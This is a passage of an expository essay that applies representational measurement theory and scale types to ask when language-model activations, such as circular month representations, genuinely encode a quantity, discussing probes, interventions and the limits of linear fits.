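# Representational measurement theory as a test of whether neural activations encode a quantity

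## Measurement theory and activations: the background

Representational measurement theory is a body of mathematics about when numbers can represent things. Psychologists and philosophers of science built most of it in the twentieth century. It explains exactly why one rod can be twice as long as another, but 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. Since about 2024, researchers studying the internals of language models have faced a similar question about when patterns of activity in a network can represent things.

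When a language model is given the name of a month, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. If the activations for all twelve months are plotted in a suitable plane, the points can form a rough circle, with January between December and February. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles for months and weekdays in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. These circles raise the question of what the network has preserved about months.

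Several answers fit the picture. The points are distinct, so the network distinguishes the months. Adjacent months in the calendar are also adjacent on the circle, so the network may preserve their order around the year. If the arcs between successive months are equal, it may also preserve steps, so that March to May is as far as August to October. An uneven ring would preserve the order but not the equal steps. A circle also gives no sense in which June is twice March, although their calendar numbers are 6 and 3. To choose between these answers, we need to know what the plotted points are and then define "preserve".

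### Activations and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has its own list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A word has a different activation at every layer, and information about it also moves to later positions in the sentence. A phrase like "the activation for Monday" is therefore ambiguous without a layer and a position. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of weekdays, includes an experiment with 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." It uses the activation of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28, at the full stop that ends the sentence rather than at either weekday name.

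An activation also depends on the other words in the sentence. To reduce this effect, researchers put the word into many sentences and average its activations. The average for one month is that month's centroid. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which shows the months as a ring, lists carrier sentences for time words, such as "The festival is held in" and "The contract ends in", each with a slot for the word. The function from the twelve months to their twelve centroids is an encoding map. This map can look much tidier than the scattered activations that were averaged to produce it.

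A space of a thousand dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the pictures come from principal component projection. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two or three of these directions, called components, gives a partial view of their arrangement. The choice of components affects what the plot shows. Engels and colleagues used the second and third when they tested their weekday points. Those points also captured only part of each activation. The researchers had first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and kept only one cluster of similar directions.

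A probe is a simple function, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a variable off the activations. If a probe recovers the month from activations it was not trained on, those activations contain the month in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports circular geometry for months at the input token of Llama-3.1-8B, yet concludes that the model computes "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts the sum back into a month in late layers. Engels and colleagues had taken the circles themselves to be the unit of computation after intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

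Researchers use interventions to investigate that dispute. In patching, they run the network on two prompts, say one with "April" and one with "July", and replace part of an activation in the first run with the corresponding part from the second. If the answer changes from the correct one for April to the correct one for July, the output depends on the replaced part.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to an activation, or move it along a chosen path, such as around the circle of months from April towards May, and observe the output. The steered activation may be one the network never produces on its own, which makes a failure hard to interpret.

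### What makes length measurable

Rods are the standard example in measurement theory because one can compare and combine them before assigning any numbers. Placing two rods side by side, with one pair of ends level, shows whether one is longer. Laying them end to end in a straight line makes a longer rod, an operation known generally as concatenation. The notation a ≿ b means that a is at least as long as b, and a ∘ b means the two rods joined.

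The rods together with these two facts about them form a relational structure, which is a set of objects with named relations or operations on them. The positive real numbers with "greater than or equal to" and addition form another. Measuring length means finding a function f from the rods to the positive numbers that meets two conditions, which Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, state as follows:

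- f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b;
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

A function like this, which maps each relation in the first structure to its counterpart in the second, is called a homomorphism. It may give two rods the same number, as it should if they are equally long. If it gives every object a different number, it is an isomorphism.

The "if and only if" is important because, if a map had to preserve only order and only in one direction, one could assign every rod the number 1. Whenever a is at least as long as b, 1 is at least 1, so the condition would hold even though the numbers don't distinguish longer rods from shorter ones. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) reserves the term "strong homomorphism" for maps that satisfy the equivalence in both directions, and everything below uses this strong version.

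Whether a suitable f exists depends on how rods behave. Otto Hölder, a German mathematician, gave axioms for this in 1901, and Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, restate them for rods in roughly this form:

- Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other, and if a is at least as long as b and b at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. (This is a weak order.)
- If a is at least as long as b, and c at least as long as d, then a joined to c is at least as long as b joined to d.
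- With three rods it makes no difference which two one joins first.
- Two joined rods are longer than either rod alone.
- If a is longer than b, some rod is short enough that b joined to it still falls short of a.
- Copies of any rod, laid end to end often enough, outrun any other rod. This is the Archimedean axiom, and it rules out rods that are infinitely longer than others.

All of these axioms except the fifth must hold if an additive measure of length exists, so one clear violation shows that none exists. For example, if rod A were longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, no numbers could represent their lengths, because three numbers cannot each be greater than the next in a circle. The fifth axiom only guarantees that there are enough rods. The Archimedean axiom is necessary, but Luce and Suppes remark that one cannot test it directly.

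*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) describes how, given the axioms, to assign lengths to rods by counting copies of them. Any rod e can serve as the unit. To find the length of a rod a, we look for whole numbers n and m such that n copies of a, laid end to end, reach no further than m copies of e. Each such pair shows that a is at most m/n units long. If three copies of a fit within five copies of e, then a is at most 5/3 units long. If seven copies of a fit within eleven of e, it is at most 11/7, which is a tighter bound. The length f(a) is the greatest number at or below all these fractions. The marks on a ruler show where successive copies of the unit end, so we don't have to lay out copies for each measurement.

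The choice of e was arbitrary, but it affects only the unit of measurement. Suppose g is another function that meets the two conditions, and let α be the number it assigns to the unit rod e. Then g(a) = α·f(a) for every rod a. To prove this, suppose instead that g(a) is smaller than α·f(a) for some rod a. Then some fraction m/n lies strictly between g(a)/α and f(a). Since m/n is smaller than f(a), it cannot be one of the upper bounds above, so n copies of a must be longer than m copies of e. But g also respects comparison and joining, so n·g(a) is greater than m·α, and g(a)/α is greater than m/n. This contradicts the choice of m/n. A similar argument rules out g(a) being larger than α·f(a). Any two additive measures of length therefore differ only by a constant factor, as inches and centimetres differ by a factor of 2.54.

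The qualifier "additive" matters because length also has a multiplicative representation. Suppes and Zinnes point out that one could replace every length x by eˣ. The order stays the same, and joining two rods now corresponds to multiplying their numbers. They write that this representation is mathematically as valid and useful as the usual one. It allows different transformations, though, because a change of unit multiplies the usual numbers by a constant k but raises the new ones to the power k.

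For this reason they define a scale as three things: the objects and their relations, the numbers and their relations, and the function between them. Nobody can determine the scale type from the assigned numbers alone. The same should hold for activations. If the activations for the twelve months form a circle, even a clean one, their coordinates alone do not determine what the circle preserves. A researcher also has to specify which relations among months are in question and which relations among points are supposed to match them.

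### The two theorems in general form

Nothing in the reasoning above is special to rods. Let A be a set of objects with relations R₁, …, Rₙ, and let N be a set of numbers with relations S₁, …, Sₙ, where each S has as many places as the R with the same index. "Longer than" has two places. "The difference between a and b is at most the difference between c and d" has four. An operation such as joining also counts as a relation, with three places: "a joined to b gives c". A homomorphism is then a function f from A to N such that, for every i and all objects a₁, …, aₖ,

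Rᵢ(a₁, …, aₖ) if and only if Sᵢ(f(a₁), …, f(aₖ)).

A representation theorem establishes that every structure satisfying certain axioms has a homomorphism into a given numerical structure. A uniqueness theorem establishes how much the assigned numbers can change while still preserving the relations. If f and g are homomorphisms from the same structure into the same numerical structure, then applying some transformation φ to f gives g. The theorem identifies the family of transformations to which φ must belong, called the admissible transformations. For rods and addition, these are multiplications by a positive constant.

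The values assigned in measurement do not have to be single numbers. Suppes and Zinnes extend the definition to vectors of any length, with relations such as which of two vectors lies closer to a third, and Rizza stresses that measurement theory does not restrict values to numbers. So a space of activations can replace the number line, with distances or angles between points as the relations between values.

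Suppes and Zinnes note that any finite structure is isomorphic to some numerical structure if one is free to invent the numerical relations. They therefore require an "appropriately chosen" numerical structure with simple and familiar relations, though they admit that they cannot define "appropriate" precisely. For example, if we assign the twelve months to distinct random points and define "next to" by listing which point follows which, the points preserve the calendar's order perfectly. A claim that activations preserve something about months therefore has content only if the relation among the points is a natural one and was chosen before examining the activations.

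The rod axioms do not transfer easily to months. They require an infinite set of rods, since one can always join two rods to make a longer one. Suppes and Zinnes blame "a too slavish imitation of the number system" for this and recommend finite versions. The set of months is finite, and there is also no obvious way to join April to June and get a third month as their sum. One can join durations, as in "two months and then three more", but a duration is not a month of the year. Any claim about equal steps between months must rest on comparing differences, for which the theory has separate axioms.

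### Scale types

The family of admissible transformations determines a scale's type. The best-known classification of scale types comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. He later added the log-interval scale.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations of x | Everyday example | A meaningless statement |
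|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers on football shirts | "Player 10 is more than player 7." |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | the Mohs scale of mineral hardness | "The step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8." |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | "20 °C is twice 10 °C." |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | the length of a rod | "This rod has length 3", with no unit |
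| Log-interval | axᵇ, with a > 0 and b > 0 | the size of a square tile, if "size" may mean side or area | "This tile is twice as big as that one." |

From the first row to the fourth, the scales permit fewer changes and their numbers carry more information. Football shirt numbers can be replaced with any others, as long as no two players end up with the same one. Hardness numbers can be changed in any way that keeps them in order. For temperature we can choose both the zero and the unit, but for length only the unit. Absolute scales, such as a count of the people in a room, permit no change.

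The less familiar log-interval scale preserves whether two ratios are equal, but not the ratios themselves. For example, a tile with twice the side of another has four times the area, so "twice as big" depends on whether one measures side or area. But if tile B exceeds tile A in side by the same factor as D exceeds C, the same is true in area. Narens and Luce report that Stevens still believed in 1959 that nobody had ever used this scale. They think he was mistaken because, by their account, classical physics has many log-interval scales that physicists treat as ratio scales by choosing particular exponents.

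Months of the year fit none of the rows well, because the sequence returns to January after December. Compass bearings and hours on a clock face also repeat. All three belong on a cyclic scale, where the starting point is arbitrary and the values return to it after a full turn.

The last column of the table depends on Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness. They call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. In their example, today's maximum temperature is 110 °F and yesterday's was 100 °F, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maxima are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. The statement that the ratio is 1.10 is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, so it is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences do stay the same. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79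 and 99 °F, the first change is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

This criterion requires a whole statement to keep its truth value under the scale's permissible transformations. It does not forbid particular arithmetic operations on particular scales, as textbooks occasionally suggest. For example, the statement that Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's is meaningless, but the statement that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful, even though computing the averages involves addition. Suppes and Zinnes concede that one might want further conditions, and Narens and Luce say it is "by no means clear" when invariance suffices.

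Applied to the month circle, the definition separates facts about a plot from facts about what a network preserves. Suppose the circle preserved only the order of the months around the year. The arc from March to April might still be as long as the arc from September to October. But that equality, like the equal steps between hardness numbers, would depend on the particular coordinates used, and other coordinates could preserve the same order without it.

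### How the theory came about

Hölder's axioms of 1901 improved on an 1887 essay by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell made concatenation the mark of "fundamental" measurement and treated quantities without it, such as density, as derived from others. This largely excluded psychology, since sensations cannot be laid end to end. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, with Campbell as a member, debated the point from 1932 to 1940. Narens and Luce write that a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible; Stevens, whose scale of loudness had been the test case, recalled mainly that the 19 members failed to agree. He replied with a 1946 paper that shifted the emphasis from addition to the transformations that leave a scale intact. He claimed that with three suitable balances one could make a set of standard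 weights without putting two of them in the same pan. In Narens and Luce's view, Stevens lacked an explicit set of axioms to show that a given procedure yields a given scale type. The philosopher Patrick Suppes brought the axioms and the scale types together from 1951 onwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, and Rizza calls Suppes and Zinnes's 1963 chapter the first comprehensive survey of the programme. In 1971 Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, which remains the main reference. It also covers conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey had introduced in 1964. This method can yield additive scales for two attributes from the way they jointly affect a third, without joining any objects.

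Representational measurement theory has only recently entered AI research. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes it as one foundation for evaluating AI systems. The paper's example is a set of systems with the relation "is at least as capable as". That example assigns numbers to whole systems, whereas the objects represented in activations are months, weekdays or integers, and their values are vectors. Training produced these vectors without anyone choosing a scale.

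## When activations count as encoding a quantity

In ordinary measurement, numbers represent physical things such as rods, but in a language model the direction is reversed, with vectors representing months or numbers. Philosophers call the thing that represents the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. Here, the vehicles are activations and the contents are months, weekdays or numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image.

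The reversal also changes what a researcher can choose. Someone measuring rods can choose the unit, but training has already fixed a trained network's encoding map. The researcher can still choose which relations among the vectors to examine. With enough freedom in that choice, one can find any pattern, so a definition of encoding has to limit the choice.

### Four conditions

Fix a layer, a token position and a set of prompts to average over. Let V be the set of values, such as the twelve months, and let f be the encoding map, which takes each value to its centroid. The activations encode V at a given scale type if four conditions hold:

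1. The claim names relations R₁, …, Rₙ among the values, and these are the relations that define the scale type.
2. Each Rᵢ has a counterpart Sᵢ among vectors, with the same number of places. The definition of Sᵢ mentions only the vectors and the network. It may use distance, order along a direction, or an operation the network performs, but not the labels that say which vector belongs to which value.
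3. The encoding map f is a homomorphism: each Rᵢ holds among values if and only if Sᵢ holds among their centroids.
4. The network's later computation depends on the relations Sᵢ. If an intervention changes how an activation is related to the others, the output changes as it would for the corresponding change of value.

The first three conditions come from measurement theory, and the requirement of use comes from philosophy and neuroscience. Interpretability researchers have not adopted this combination as a standard, so judging a published result by it means drawing an inference from that result. Centroids are noisy, so real activations can satisfy the third condition only approximately.

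The table gives examples of relations that could be paired in this way.

| Scale type | Relation among values | Possible relation among vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | a and b are the same month | the two vectors coincide |
| Ordinal | a comes before b in the year | a's vector lies further back along a fixed direction |
| Cyclic | going forward from a, one meets b before c | going round a fixed plane from a's vector, one meets b's before c's |
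| Interval | the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from c to d | the same comparison between steps along a fixed direction |
| Ratio | the numbers a and b add up to c | an operation in the network takes the vectors of a and b to the vector of c |

Suppose the month centroids form an evenly spaced ring, but later layers use them only to look up the number of days in each month. Any twelve distinguishable points would work equally well, so nothing in the network depends on the ring. By this definition, the activations would encode the months only at the nominal level.

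### Features as metric spaces

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give the nearest published account in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, they propose the interval from 1900 to 1999, with the number of years between two dates as the distance. For dates within a year, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the calendar. They work out what the vectors preserve under increasingly strong assumptions about the encoding map.

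A one-to-one map guarantees only that different values have different vectors. If the map is also continuous, a small change in value makes only a small change in the vector. Modell and colleagues consider only closed and bounded sets of values, for which the inverse of such a map must be continuous too. The vectors then have the same topology as the values, so an interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself and a circle becomes a closed loop. The map may still stretch and bend the interval or circle.

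A continuous map of an interval preserves order up to reversal. The vector for 1940 lies between those for 1939 and 1941, but nothing marks which end of the curve is later. A continuous map of a circle preserves cyclic order, again up to direction. Continuity adds nothing for a finite set of separate points, because every map from such a set is continuous. A claim that twelve centroids have the topology of the twelve months is therefore only nominal. Getting order from it requires treating the months as a sample from a continuous year.

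The strongest assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Modell and colleagues scale their vectors to length one and assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values and falls as that distance grows from zero. From this they prove that the encoding map preserves path lengths, up to a choice of unit. In outline, two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. A vector has cosine similarity 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. For two values a small distance t apart, the cosine similarity is therefore about 1 + g′(0)·t², where g′(0) is negative, and their vectors are about √(−2g′(0))·t apart. A path is made up of such small steps, so its length among the vectors is √(−2g′(0)) times its length among the values.

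For years, this would amount to an interval scale, up to reversal. One could compare the step from 1910 to 1920 with the step from 1950 to 1970 by measuring along the curve. Straight-line distances between the vectors could be misleading, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

Modell and colleagues tested this on activations for years from layer 7 of GPT-2, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the relevant directions. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. The order of the points by distance from 1900 almost exactly matched the order of the years, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. The distances were not proportional to the number of years elapsed, because recent years were spaced farther apart along the curve. The researchers then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released.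 On that scale, the distance from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times the distance from 1900 to 1910. The fit became nearly linear, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99, and the rank correlation stayed the same.

This is good evidence for order but weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale, which the researchers tried only after the plain one failed. Some scale was bound to fit, because we can label each point on any curve that has finite length and doesn't cross itself with its distance along the curve from one end. Differences between these labels exactly match distances along the curve. The logarithmic result is still informative because the formula is simple and its one constant has an independent meaning.

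The plain circular distance between dates of the year fitted text embeddings from an OpenAI model well, with a correlation of 0.97. The match appeared only after the researchers projected the embeddings onto the first few principal components, and they found clear structure in the components they had dropped. All of these tests compare distances or ranks, so they provide evidence about whether the map preserves relations, but they don't show whether the network uses those relations.

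### The triviality objection

The freedom to choose a scale after looking at the curve is a mild case of an older problem. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, because any collection of enough things has relations with the required structure. Applied to activations, the argument runs as follows:

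1. The network has twelve different vectors for the twelve months.
2. A relation between vectors is a set of pairs of vectors, and any set of pairs will do.
3. Take any relation R between months. The pairs (f(a), f(b)) for which R(a, b) holds are a set of pairs of vectors, so they form a relation S.
4. No two months share a vector, so R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds.
5. Activations encode a structure if some relation among them mirrors it.
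6. Therefore the activations encode every structure that twelve things can have.

The same argument works for relations with three or more places. The twelve months can be put in 479,001,600 different orders, and the same twelve vectors mirror all of them, including alphabetical order. On this account, saying that a network encodes calendar order means only that it has twelve distinct vectors for the months.

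The third and fourth steps are plain logic, and the first is usually true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny either that any set of pairs counts as a relation or that mirroring is enough for encoding. Suppes and Zinnes took the first option by requiring an "appropriately chosen" numerical structure, though they defined this requirement loosely.

Unlike a pile of rods, a neural network has an architecture that performs a known set of operations, which gives some guidance about which relations between its activations matter. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. Attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, compute dot products between transformed activations, so dot products are plausible candidates for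 such relations in a transformer. Mallory finds no comparable operation between the embeddings of different words in an older recurrent network, which compresses its input into a single vector.

A claim that activations are equal distances apart depends on exactly where in the computation one measures. The next layer first multiplies the activation by a matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. This can turn an evenly spaced ring of months into an ellipse, on which neighbouring months are no longer equally far apart. A claim about equal differences is less fragile, because if f(b) − f(a) = f(d) − f(c) before the multiplication, the two differences are still equal afterwards.

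### Why a linear fit to twelve months proves nothing

Order along a direction is a simple relation that a single later unit could read. It is still a risky choice, because a space with thousands of dimensions has very many directions, and training a probe uses the labels to search through them.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be n vectors in d dimensions, and let y₁, …, yₙ be any target numbers. A linear probe has a vector of weights w and a constant b, and its output for x is w·x + b. An exact fit requires w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i. Subtracting the equation for x₁ from each of the others removes b and leaves n − 1 equations:

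w·(xᵢ − x₁) = yᵢ − y₁, for i = 2, …, n.

The vectors are affinely independent if the n − 1 differences xᵢ − x₁ are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. The equations then have a solution w for any targets, and setting b = y₁ − w·x₁ satisfies the equation for x₁ as well. Affine independence is possible exactly when d is at least n − 1.

For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane do not lie on one line, so they are affinely independent. The function w·x + b with w = (−7, 35) and b = 5 maps them to the arbitrary targets 5, −2 and 40.

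In a space of at least eleven dimensions, a little noise is enough to make the centroids of the twelve months affinely independent. A linear probe can then recover the numbers 1 to 12 from the centroids without error, but it can recover the months' alphabetical ranks or twelve random numbers equally well. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the network encodes the order of the months. Similarly, the centroids for 26 numbers need only 25 dimensions, so a perfect fit at every layer of a language model would not be surprising.

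The same objection applies to plots. With two linear probes, one for each coordinate, a researcher can find a linear projection that places the months evenly around a circle in any order. Principal component analysis is safer because it ignores the labels, but a researcher who searches several components for a ring regains some freedom to choose the projection.

Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might spread its values out in this way because linear readouts can then compute more functions of them. If the activations for a number z between 0 and 1 lie on a simple arc, a linear readout can recover z. If the curve bends through p + 2 dimensions in a suitable way, a linear readout can compute any polynomial in z up to degree p. At the extreme, where the vectors are affinely independent, a linear readout can compute any function of the month, such as its length or its season. Because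 so many readouts work, the success of any one is weak evidence of what the activations encode.

A linear fit becomes informative when the space has few dimensions. Suppose the months are evenly spaced on a circle and the probe can use only the two coordinates of the circle's plane. The best linear function of those coordinates accounts for about 63% of the variance in the month numbers 1 to 12, so a perfect fit would show that the probe had used something outside the plane.

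### Held-out values

Researchers normally test a probe on data it was not trained on. Suppose they train a probe on a thousand sentences about all twelve months and test it on a thousand new sentences about the same months. The probe could succeed by learning where each month's cluster lies and attaching a number to it. Its success would show only that the months are distinguishable, which is a nominal claim. To test a claim about order or steps, the researchers have to leave some months out of training and test the probe on those.

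A linear probe can fit every month perfectly and still fail on months left out of the fit. Suppose the twelve month centroids are equally far from one another, which is possible in eleven dimensions. This arrangement preserves the months' identity and nothing else, yet a linear probe can fit the numbers 1 to 12 exactly. If we leave out January, many probes fit the other eleven months exactly, so we use the one with the smallest weights. By symmetry, January's point lies directly above the centre of the other eleven, and the probe's output for it is the average of their targets, (2 + 3 + … + 12)/11 = 7. If we leave out December instead, the output is 6. The held-out prediction therefore falls from 7 to 6 as the true number rises from 1 to 12.

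If the centroids lay at equal steps along a line, a probe fitted without April would give April the value 4. A list of pairs like the one in Newman's argument gives no value for a month that is not on the list.

Held-out values also solve a problem with the second condition, which forbids using labels to find the direction. Researchers seldom know in advance which direction might order the months, so they use labels to find it. They can choose the direction using the labels of some months, then keep it fixed for the rest. For the held-out months, this is equivalent to choosing the direction without labels. With only seven weekdays or twelve months, few values can be held out, so a successful prediction may be partly due to luck.

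### Use by the network

Even a relation that extends to new values may play no part in the computation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, addresses this problem from a philosophical tradition that explains representation by shared structure. Williams agrees that structural correspondences are too common to establish representation by themselves and requires that the system exploit them. Exploitation has two conditions, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

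Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the relation. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour and their colours happen to match some relation in a person's surroundings. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

Success relevance means that the system does its task well because of the correspondence. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

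An ordinary patching experiment is not enough to show that activations meet these requirements. Replacing April's activation with July's shows at most that the output depends on which vector is present, which would also be true of a lookup table. Testing the relation requires intervening on it, for example by shifting the activations for different months by the same step and checking whether each answer advances by the same amount.

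Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) that comes closer to showing that later processing depends on differences between activation vectors. They asked language models for the capital of Poland and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activation, which changes the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added that vector to activations for China and Somalia, the results were Beijing and Mogadishu. The same vector thus had the same kind of effect from different starting points. The evidence is incomplete because the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases and often raised the rank of the right capital without making it the answer. Williams considers it speculative that models also compute and compare such differences.

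Success relevance is harder to establish for a model that handles only text. Williams notes that activations might mirror the world only because they mirror the statistics of language, which mirror the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had written about it yet. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about geography but right about the likely next word. Whether that answer counts as a success depends on the model's task, which Williams determines from the model's training.

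It is difficult to tell whether activations for month names encode calendar order or patterns of word use. If words for neighbouring months occur in similar sentences, word use has much the same cyclic order as the calendar, so an experiment on cyclic order alone cannot distinguish the two. The experiment would also need cases where they differ, such as two months that are far apart in the year but often appear in the same phrases.

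Neuroscientists have had to decide what counts as representation for much longer. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort their evidence under four headings, which they illustrate with the ripeness of an apple:

- Sensitivity: one can infer the ripeness from the neural response.
- Specificity: differences in ripeness account for most of the variation in the response.
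- Invariance: among equally ripe apples, the response does not change with other features, such as colour.
- Functionality: the brain uses the response, for example in deciding whether to eat the apple.

They define the first three in terms of mutual information, I(s; r), which measures how much knowing the response r reduces uncertainty about the feature s. Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), where H(s) is the total uncertainty about s. It ranges from 0, when the response gives no information about s, to 1, when the response determines s exactly.

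Mutual information between a set of separate values and a response doesn't depend on the values' names or order. Relabeling the months at random doesn't change H(s), I(s; r), sensitivity, specificity or invariance. In measurement theory's terms, sensitivity, specificity and invariance are nominal measures when applied to months. Pohl and colleagues leave the question of which value a particular pattern stands for to an extension of their framework. The scale types add a description of which relations among the values the patterns preserve.

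Invariance still matters for claims about scale because quantities often vary together. In the parietal cortex, an area towards the top and back of the brain, some neurons respond to the number of items in view. One study found that the number they responded to most also depended on the size of the items, which suggests that they respond to a mixture of number and size. A ring of month activations might similarly reflect typical temperature or day length, which both rise and fall once a year. Prompts set in the northern and southern hemispheres would help separate these from the calendar.

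Pohl and colleagues hold that correlations cannot establish that the brain uses information, because use is causal. A brain area may carry information about ripeness only because activity spills over from elsewhere, and contribute nothing to the decision. They give most weight to interventions that change neural activity without changing the stimulus. For example, when researchers stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond to one direction of motion, the monkey's reports shifted towards that direction.

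### Interventions with unrestricted maps

Intervention alone cannot settle whether activations encode a quantity, so the restrictions on relations and maps are still needed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for a place in the network that holds each one. An invertible function, called an alignment map, rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two runs of the network, swaps the variable between two runs of the algorithm, and checks whether the outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

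Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is permitted, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
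- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The result resembles Newman's. Because each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can sort the activations by whatever variable the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can send the new coordinates back to an activation that happens to produce the required output. The swaps then succeed even if the network never computed the variable.

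The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find them by training flexible nonlinear maps. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The team used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. They aligned it perfectly even with models whose weights were still random. The theorem does not cover these random models because they cannot do the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In a separate experiment on a small network, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which the researchers attributed to the maps' limited capacity.

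Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat this as evidence for linear encoding but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

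A further experiment supports requiring held-out values. The nonlinear maps did poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, because they had learned something specific to the training names. For the corresponding test with months, one would fit a map of limited form on ten of them, move an activation to where the map places an eleventh, and check whether the model answers as it would for that month.

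## Categories and order

### Sameness

The only relation on a nominal scale is sameness. For the months of the year, a nominal claim about centroids is almost trivial, because twelve averages of real activations will practically always differ. The claim has more content if the objects are individual occurrences of month names in sentences and a ~ b means that a and b name the same month. This relation is transitive (if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c), so the corresponding relation between vectors must be too. Being less than one unit apart is not transitive, because of three points at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line, each is less than one unit from the next, but the outer two are 1.6 units apart. A rule that divides the space into twelve regions, such as "assign each activation to the nearest centroid", does give a transitive relation, which is being in the same region.

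Researchers can test the claim by fixing the regions with one kind of sentence and checking them on another. The claim fails if April and May often land in the same region, or if April in a recipe lands outside the region it occupied in news reports. Numbers allow a harder test, because "3" and "three" have the same value. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *The Representational Geometry of Number* that digits and number words occupy separate areas of activation space, so regions fitted to digits might misplace the words.

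Patching in July's activation in place of April's tests whether the output depends on which month is present. That is enough to test a nominal claim, but not a claim about order.

On a nominal scale, any one-to-one relabelling is admissible, so the distances between clusters have no meaning. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) project activations linearly so that their distances match those of a proposed shape as closely as possible, then measure the mismatch on held-out data. Their shapes include lines, circles and a "cluster" shape, in which any two different values are the same distance apart. A nominal scale doesn't require equal distances, so a poor score for the cluster shape is not evidence against a nominal encoding.

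### When numbers can represent an order

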